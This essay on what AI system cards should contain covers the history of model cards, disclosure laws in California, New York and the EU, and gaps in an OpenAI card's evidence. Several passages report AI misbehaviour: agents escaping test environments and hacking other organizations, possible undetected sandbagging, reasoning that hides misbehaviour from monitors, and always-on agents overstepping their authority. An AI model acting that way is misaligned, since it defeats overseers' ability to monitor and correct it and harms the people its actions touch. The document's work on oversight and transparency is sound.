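# What AI system cards should contain, from elicitation details to post-deployment monitoring

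## What a system card is and who uses it

A system card is a document that a developer publishes about an AI model as released, describing the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the measures it took against them. The large AI companies usually publish one on the day they release a new model. For example, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* with the model on 3 September 2026 and revised it several times that month.

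The card begins with a log of those revisions and an overview in seven points. The first is that Astra reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A short section on training data follows, then an account of how OpenAI controlled the model inside the company before launch. Most of the rest is test results, in more than 70 figures and about 30 tables. They cover harmful requests, attempts to trick the model out of its restrictions, health questions, factual errors, deception of users, and help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the nonprofit SecureBio, contributed findings. The card also reports that Astra's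 written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably detect the model deliberately underperforming on a test. The main part ends with a long description of protective measures.

### The basic terms

A *model card*, the older and usually shorter form, describes a single trained model. A system card also covers what surrounds the model when people use it, such as filters, access rules and monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, notes in its glossary that many people call system cards model cards too, and that documents under either name tend to mix information about the model with information about the wider system.

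*Release* means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. Before release, there is often *internal deployment*, in which the company's own staff use the model for work such as programming. A model can already do damage at this stage. OpenAI had already tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident in which earlier models misbehaved severely during difficult hacking exercises. For Astra, OpenAI's policy required protection even for internal use, and the company paused internal work that did not yet comply.

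*Safeguards* are the measures that limit harm from a model: training it to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (smaller programs that screen conversations), limits on access, and monitoring. A developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a specified level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, at High for biology and chemistry, and below High for the ability to improve AI.

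Whether a model crosses a threshold depends partly on *elicitation*, the prompts, tools, computing budget, training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out what it can do. The result can also depend on how testers score refusals. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that people pick up only in a laboratory, and OpenAI set the warning line at 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. For some other tests, OpenAI used a *helpful-only model*, a version without trained refusals. Even so, it describes its results as a lower bound, since more prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more.

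A *risk report* is a different document from a system card. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced risk reports in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), and the July 2026 version still has a section on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, compares them with system cards. Both describe threats, test results and safeguards, but a risk report also judges the overall risk. It comes out every few months rather than with a particular model, and covers all of the company's public models and some that it uses only internally.

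### From model cards to system cards

The model card came first, and it was a response to unfair errors. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and with other researchers she went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Nobody outside the companies could have learned this from the documentation, where there was any. The errors surfaced only once the systems were in use. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, hence the usual date of 2019 for the proposal. It has nine sections:

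| Section | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, version, type, licence, where to send questions |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses outside that scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, how the developer estimated variation |
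| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, any preprocessing |
| Training data | The same for the training data, where the developer can share it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group, and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Ethical questions that arose in development |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice to users |

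Quantitative analyses were the central part of the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Average accuracy can hide failures on particular groups, so a developer should report accuracy separately for women and men, for older and younger people, and for combinations such as older women. Mitchell and colleagues compared this to car safety, where crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics were introduced only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. They gave two worked examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. They also left companies considerable discretion over what to disclose, since a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

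Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, argued that describing the model, as a card of this kind does, is often not enough. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of a program that classifies images, which may help to flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. A reader learns little about either product from a description of the classifier alone. Meta's first system card therefore described the whole process by which Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Another 22 followed with Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023). *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea. Meta's cards were explanations for people without deep technical knowledge, though, and their purpose has little in common with that of the Astra card.

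The modern system card took shape at OpenAI. In 2022 the company published an account of risks and limitations with the preview of its image generator DALL·E 2. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to that account, whose web address already contains the words "system card". In March 2023 OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, about a much more capable language model. A footnote in it names both model cards and system cards as inspiration and explains that the system includes use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card was 60 pages long, according to *GPT-4*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had in mind one or two pages.

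For that card, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe the model, and compared an early version with few protections to the version it launched. The twelve areas of risk it listed include bias and unequal quality of service, the worries of 2019, but also weapons, cybersecurity, influence operations and "risky emergent behaviors". To assess the last of these, the Alignment Research Center, an independent research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI covered more risks than before but disclosed less about how it had built the model. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety.

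The purpose changed partly because the models changed. A smile detector has a specific use, so its developer can write that use down and measure which people it works less well for. A general-purpose model has no specific use, so it makes more sense to ask about the worst thing somebody could do with it. Once models act on their own for long stretches, developers also have to ask what they might do unasked. This is a question of *alignment*, the extent to which a model acts as its developer and users intend. The Astra card has a long section on alignment and another on whether monitors could spot a misaligned model. None of its ten main sections is about fairness between groups of people.

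The change has gone further at some companies than at others. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety keywords in the cards of models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Terms for information security appeared in the cards of 288 models, terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and terms for harmful bias in 183. Keyword counts are a crude measure, since one sentence of boilerplate counts as much as a chapter. The paper also found that safety vocabulary depends more on who wrote the card than on the model's popularity or technical characteristics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documents from five large developers and also found wide differences. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety testing, while Meta's for Llama 4 emphasized environmental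 footprint and fine-tuning.

### The readers and their decisions

Mitchell and colleagues expected a wide readership, from software developers and policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. Customers are perhaps the most obvious readers today. A business that lets Astra work in its files wants to know whether anything will stop the model if it oversteps. OpenAI runs a monitoring system that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation, and the card describes the limits of its coverage. The system does not cover Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces that connect other companies' software to the model. In another, the Responses API, certain requests can trigger an alert, but OpenAI cannot pause them automatically. A security team can use this information to choose an interface. There is some evidence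 that documentation influences users in general. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people download a model, although download counts don't show whether anyone read about the risks.

Outside researchers use system cards to judge developers and to choose what to examine next. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, for example, grades companies on individual transparency criteria. In *OpenAI*, its score sheet for GPT-4, the center awarded a point for disclosure about data curation because of one section of the GPT-4 system card, and withheld the point for data augmentation.

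A regulator may use a system card to decide whether to open an investigation and what to ask for first. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, suggested this use to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, which collected such comments in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). This was a prediction, not a report of an actual case. Where the law now requires developers to publish safety documents, a regulator also has to decide whether the developer has complied.

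Journalists, who shape what the public hears about a launch, read system cards. One press article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, called OpenAI's cautious preview of DALL·E 2 a positive step, but criticized it by quoting the company's own warning that even a harmless preview could spur others to invest in the same technology. Industry analysts read cards similarly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), published the day after Astra's release, put the decline in monitorability in its opening summary, next to the model's benchmark results.

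The developer's own staff make the largest decision, whether to launch at all, but they don't base it on the public card. The safeguards section of the Astra card summarizes an internal report, which includes details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, such as information useful to attackers. That report informed the recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the leadership's final decision. Staff also use old cards as a baseline for new models, with some care, because tests and grading methods change. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones.

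People who are affected by a model without choosing to be, the last group on the 2019 list, have gained the least from these documents. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told NTIA that long model cards and system cards were "incredibly important" but not serving users or affected communities.

No common standard sets out what a system card should say, so anyone who writes or judges one has to decide. NTIA pointed to Meta as an example. Meta broke down the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, with 67% from a single web collection, but for LLaMA 2 it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. A reader cannot tell from such a gap whether a company is hiding the information, doesn't have it, or thought it unimportant.

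Developers also have to decide when to publish each part of a system card. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added an explanation of how its alignment tests related to the model's training and how little a clean result proves. After nineteen days, it corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra before launch and considered the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence either way. A customer who chose the model on the first day had the wrong health scores and lacked the explanation. Waiting to publish until everything is complete would either delay the release or leave that customer with nothing to read when deciding.

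## What the law requires developers to publish, and when

California requires developers of the largest models to publish a short report by the day of release, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union requires a much fuller report, but developers send it to a regulator instead of publishing it. After release, most of what developers must report goes to the authorities in confidence.

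### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original text with wording close to California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, found that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

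Both laws apply to a *frontier developer*, a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on a *large frontier developer*, a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the threshold measures computation rather than capability, a company that trains a very capable model efficiently can fall outside both laws. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

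Large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a standing policy on how they manage catastrophic risk. It covers capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, incident response and the risks of using models internally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy of this kind. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

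The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the developer's website, a means of contact, the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report. New York's section on *Transparency requirements* (2026) has the same list and the same rule about system cards.

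"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use. The act's *Definitions* (2026) and the matching Californian text exclude lending the model to an outside tester. A limited preview for selected customers probably counts as deployment.

Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias or bad medical advice. A company could probably meet the whole requirement in a few pages, and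 much of the GPT-6 Astra card goes beyond it.

Neither law mentions elicitation. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 does not prescribe any particular standards for the disclosures. A developer must summarize the results of its risk assessments but need not disclose how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use or whether testers had removed its refusals. A report can therefore satisfy the law without giving readers enough information to tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limited capabilities or inadequate testing.

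The laws don't require developers to publish anything about how a model behaves in real use. After release, a developer must publish a new transparency report only if it substantially modifies the model, and it decides in its own framework what counts as substantial. New York may later require more. Its section on *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the state office that administers the act consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical incident. The office could therefore require developers to publish information after release without another vote in the legislature.

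Both states forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The ban would not have covered OpenAI's mistaken health scores for Astra in any case, because they had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

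The public framework covers internal deployment only as general policy. Every three months, a large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can follow another reasonable schedule if it informs the Office of Emergency Services in California, or if the state office agrees in New York. Both states exempt these summaries from their public records laws.

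So are reports of *critical safety incidents*, of which there are four kinds:

- someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

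California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York's section on *Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from the time the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The list of reportable incidents might not cover an AI agent that broke into another company's network but injured nobody and did modest damage. The public will see only anonymized annual totals, starting in 2027 in California and in 2028 in New York.

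Unlike California, New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current statement of its ownership, addresses and contacts (*Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes, and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day.

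For other violations, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million each. New York's section on *Violations* (2026) sets a maximum of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one, and gives private parties no right to sue. These penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report, but these penalties don't apply to them. California also forbids a company to retaliate against employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general that it has broken the law, so employees could reveal that a card is false.

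### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act states these obligations in broad terms. The details are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

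A signatory needs a framework broadly similar to the one in the American laws but more demanding. For instance, the framework must include an estimate of when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The signatory must confirm the framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the EU market, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the condition for systemic risk.

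Before release, the company must also complete a full risk assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the same process applies before a significant update. It judged that the chapter set a standard "far beyond current industry practices".

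The company records the outcome in a *model report* and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is normally due by the day of release. The code allows up to 15 more business days only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company has already sent an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Even then, the full assessment must be complete before the model goes on the market.

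A company must update its model report within a reasonable time if something seriously undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, such as an incident, a new way of using the model or a discovery that the tests were unsound. If the cause is a change the company plans, such as giving the model new tools, it must finish the update before customers get the changed version. It must send each update to the AI Office within five business days. A company must also update the reports for its most capable models every six months. It can skip this update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already passed a full assessment. Companies that replace their best model every few months may therefore rarely have to make the six-month update.

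The code is much stricter about elicitation than the American laws. Testers must use methods that are at least state of the art and that match what a realistic attacker could do, and the model report must explain how they elicited the model's abilities. The code also requires monitoring after release, and the results feed into the continuing risk assessment. It only partly covers internal deployment. A company's framework must take account of models it is developing or using, and lighter tests continue throughout a model's life, but the company must deliver a model report only when it places a model on the market.

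The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish only summaries of the framework and model report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They can therefore give the elicitation details to the AI Office without publishing them. Separately, the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

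The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The break-in that might not meet the American definitions would probably fall under the five-day rule if it was serious. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that violate the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

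### The White House accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The president called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

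The one-page accord describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a board committee oversees the whole arrangement. The accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single method of testing (Kumari, *US AI accord*). None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

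The companies and the White House agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

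### Enforcement so far

The known investigations in the United States rest on consumer protection law. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The agency is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which it has long used against companies that broke their privacy promises. That power could also cover a misleading system card, even for a model too small to fall under SB 53.

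In October, the European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. Unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies as of 6 December, according to the latest report, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

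The outcome could decide how far the AI Act applies before a model is released. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers dispute that it covers these cases at all. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission adopts that view and the courts agree, companies will have legal duties over unreleased models they are still testing.

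### The duties side by side

| Source | Duty | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York | Publish transparency report or system card | Release or substantial modification | By release |
| California, New York | Publish revised framework with reasons | Material change to it | 30 days |
| California, New York | Send the state a summary of internal-use risk assessments | Elapsed time | Every three months, or another accepted schedule |
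| California | Report critical safety incident to the state | Discovery | 15 days |
| New York | Report critical safety incident to the state | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| California, New York | Alert an authority to imminent danger | Discovery | 24 hours |
| New York | File disclosure statement | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Beforehand, then every two years or on a change |
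| EU code | Confirm framework | Planned release | Two weeks before |
| EU code | Give model report to the AI Office | Release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| EU code | Update model report | Weakened safety case, or elapsed time | Reasonable time; every six months for the most capable models |
| EU code | Report serious incident | Learning of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days |
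| White House accord (voluntary) | Form internal team, hire outside auditor | Fixed date | 31 December 2026 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Adopt minimum internal standards | Fixed date | 31 January 2027 |

### An imaginary release in December 2026

Suppose a large American developer releases a new model in the United States and the EU on 15 December 2026. Training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and the company has signed both the EU code and the White House accord. It must have published its framework in California before the release and confirmed its EU framework by 1 December.

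On the day it releases a model, the developer must publish the transparency report California requires. The report can be the system card, as long as it includes the seven basic facts and the summaries about catastrophic risk. New York does not require anything yet. The developer must also give the EU's AI Office a model report or, if the office accepts the delay, an interim one. By release day, it must have finished the full EU risk assessment and published the summary of its training content.

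Other deadlines follow within weeks, even if there is no incident. The internal team and outside auditor should be in place by 31 December. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, so the developer needs a published framework that meets New York's terms and a disclosure statement on file by then. The act requires a transparency report at deployment, so the developer of a model released in December appears not to need one until it substantially modifies the model. If the developer used the EU extension, the full model report is due around 7 January, allowing for Christmas Day and New Year's Day. The accord's minimum standards follow on 31 January. An incident at any point would start the much shorter reporting periods.

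**Within months**, the developer sends California its next confidential summary on internal use and begins sending similar summaries to New York. The California summary is due by mid-March if the developer follows the standard schedule. The developer must also send the AI Office an updated model report by mid-June 2027 if the model is still among its most capable and no exception applies. Each state also expects the developer to review its framework within the year.

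## What a card should contain on the day of release

Meeting California's requirements would take only a few pages, so the card's author decides most of what goes into it. It helps to draft the items in the order below, because each relies on the ones above it. A test result means little until the reader knows which model version produced it, and nobody can judge a safeguard without knowing which risk it addresses.

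| Item | What the author writes | Who needs it, and for what decision |
|---|---|---|
| Model and configurations | Versions, settings and products covered; the version behind each result | Customers choosing between versions |
| Training in outline | Kinds of data, cutoff date, main methods, range of computing used | Researchers deciding which test results to believe; regulators deciding whether a law applies |
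| Risk claims | One sentence per serious risk, specific enough to be wrong | Journalists and policymakers deciding what to raise in public |
| Evidence | Tests, results, testers, and the result that would have changed the claim | Outside researchers deciding what to re-examine |
| Safeguards | What each measure does, whom it covers, how often it fails or blocks harmless work | Security teams deciding where to allow the model |
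| Remaining risk | What could still go wrong with the safeguards on | Banks, hospitals and other exposed organizations deciding whether to add protection |
| Release decision | Who decided, when, and by what standard | Regulators deciding whether the company followed its own framework |
| Gaps in testing | Versions, settings and risks without results, with reasons | Outside testers choosing their next project |

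### The model and its variants

In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is the widely available version, and its classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security work such as writing exploits. When they block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A biologist who pays for Fable gets another model's work some of the time, and needs to know how that model performs too. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards. Organizations can apply for it through a vetting programme, and Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without the cybersecurity vetting.

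One card can cover both versions if it labels each result with the configuration that produced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes them as two configurations of one model. Some results carry over from one to the other. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which announced a still earlier pair, Anthropic reported how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar. That inference was reasonable because classifiers don't change the model's own tendencies, but they do change what a user can get out of it. The benchmark scores in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* come from runs with the safeguards on, unless otherwise noted. These are the right scores for a customer, but they may understate what somebody who got past the safeguards could do.

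OpenAI also offers Astra under more than one set of safeguards. OpenAI found that the model completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that proves a flaw is real) under the standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders.

Other variants differ in how much computing they use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computing on each answer. According to 4o4-ai's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, a summary of OpenAI's card, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately only "in certain cases", where the extra computing could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. For everything else, readers have to assume that the results for the ordinary GPT-5.5 also apply to Pro. When a developer repeats only some tests on a variant, the card should list those tests and explain why the other results still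 apply.

OpenAI did give such an explanation for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra. It skipped the tests for Critical biological capability because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test at the High level, and Sol had not reached any of the Critical lines. Readers can check this argument against the scores, but it isn't conclusive, because a less capable model can still do better on a particular Critical test. Sol came closer to the line than Astra, the more capable model overall, on a test that asks a model to predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve.

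A new product can change how the same model behaves. On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, and added an appendix about them to Astra's card. In one test, a dot worked through a series of related tasks while the limits of its authority kept changing, often without anybody telling it. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for overstepping those limits when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. It rated the violations as moderate and saw no severe ones. A customer with only the original card would not have known that dots overstepped their limits more often in longer series of tasks.

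Developers have sometimes wanted to report less about model variants. Fortune reported in 2025 that Google planned a fuller safety report only "once per model family". A governance expert warned that versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. A sensible rule would be to retest whenever a variant has different weights, compute, tools or safeguards, or to explain in a sentence or two why the old results still hold.

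Testers sometimes examine a version of a model that is never released. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version is the cautious choice for judging dangerous capabilities, but the results overstate how well the released model will perform for customers who want to use it for research.

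### Training in outline

The Astra card describes training in two short paragraphs. OpenAI used "diverse datasets", filtered them partly to reduce personal information, and taught the model to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The training section doesn't give the data's sources, the amount of computing or the date when the data ends. That date matters because a model may remember the answers to older problems. Readers can estimate it only from a hacking test much later in the card, which uses flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the cutoff.

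Other developers disclose no more about how they build their models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training section for version 5.2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for training data and architecture. This saves space, but the newer card should then state what has changed since the older one.

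A card can usefully outline how a model was trained without revealing the exact method. It could give the main kinds of training data, the cutoff date, whether the company trained on customers' conversations, and whether the computing used for training passed the American or European threshold. It should also mention any training that resembles the safety tests. It can link to the summary of training content that the EU requires.

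### One claim from threat to conclusion

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines cards and safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It proposes that an outsider should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. If a step is missing, the reader has to trust the company's judgement. OpenAI's argument that it could release Astra despite the model's High biological capability includes most of these steps but has gaps.

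OpenAI starts from the threat of a novice trying to make a known pathogen with the model's help. It hypothesizes that such a person mainly lacks laboratory skill, especially the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Any developer is partly guessing at this stage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the company drew its scenarios from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement, and that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain.

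To measure the skill in question, OpenAI ran four tests and set a warning line for each from the scores of human experts.

| Test | Questions | Warning line | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
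| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

With refusals counted as correct, Astra was above three of the four lines, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. However, all four are written tests, and answering a question about a failed experiment is different from guiding a beginner through an experiment. OpenAI mentions earlier studies with people in real laboratories and says further studies may change its conclusion, but the card does not report the earlier results. The omission does little harm here, because if the written tests exaggerate the danger, OpenAI will have applied some unnecessary safeguards.

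It matters more for OpenAI's finding that Astra falls short of Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert design a new threat. Astra missed the line on all four of those tests. In one, it had to predict how well three bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, and its best score was 0.45 against a line of 0.75. But OpenAI calls the lines preliminary, and three of them rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If a line is too high, a dangerous model would be left with safeguards that are too weak.

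The card should next describe the safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, a second model checks them and blocks dangerous answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. A card should always report both figures, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first. When Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, it added that the safeguards are as robust as before. Without that second claim, readers couldn't tell whether the classifiers had improved or become laxer.

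OpenAI then concludes that the safeguards are sufficient for a public launch, without explaining why it can accept that 17.1% of the harmful requests got through. Its general argument is that a novice would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a single leak is not a great worry. This is plausible, but it depends on numbers that the card lacks. Suppose a novice needs answers to five questions, and each request has an independent 17.1% chance of success. Asking each question once gives about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting all five answers. With ten tries at each question, the chance is about 44%. Real requests aren't independent, and OpenAI might well ban the account long before the fiftieth request. A reader would need to know how quickly OpenAI usually bans such accounts.

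The answers that get through also differ in how dangerous they are, as SecureBio pointed out when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. To complete the argument, OpenAI would have to add how dangerous those answers were, how long a suspicious account stays active, and what result would have stopped the launch. It could publish the first two as ranges if exact figures would help an attacker.

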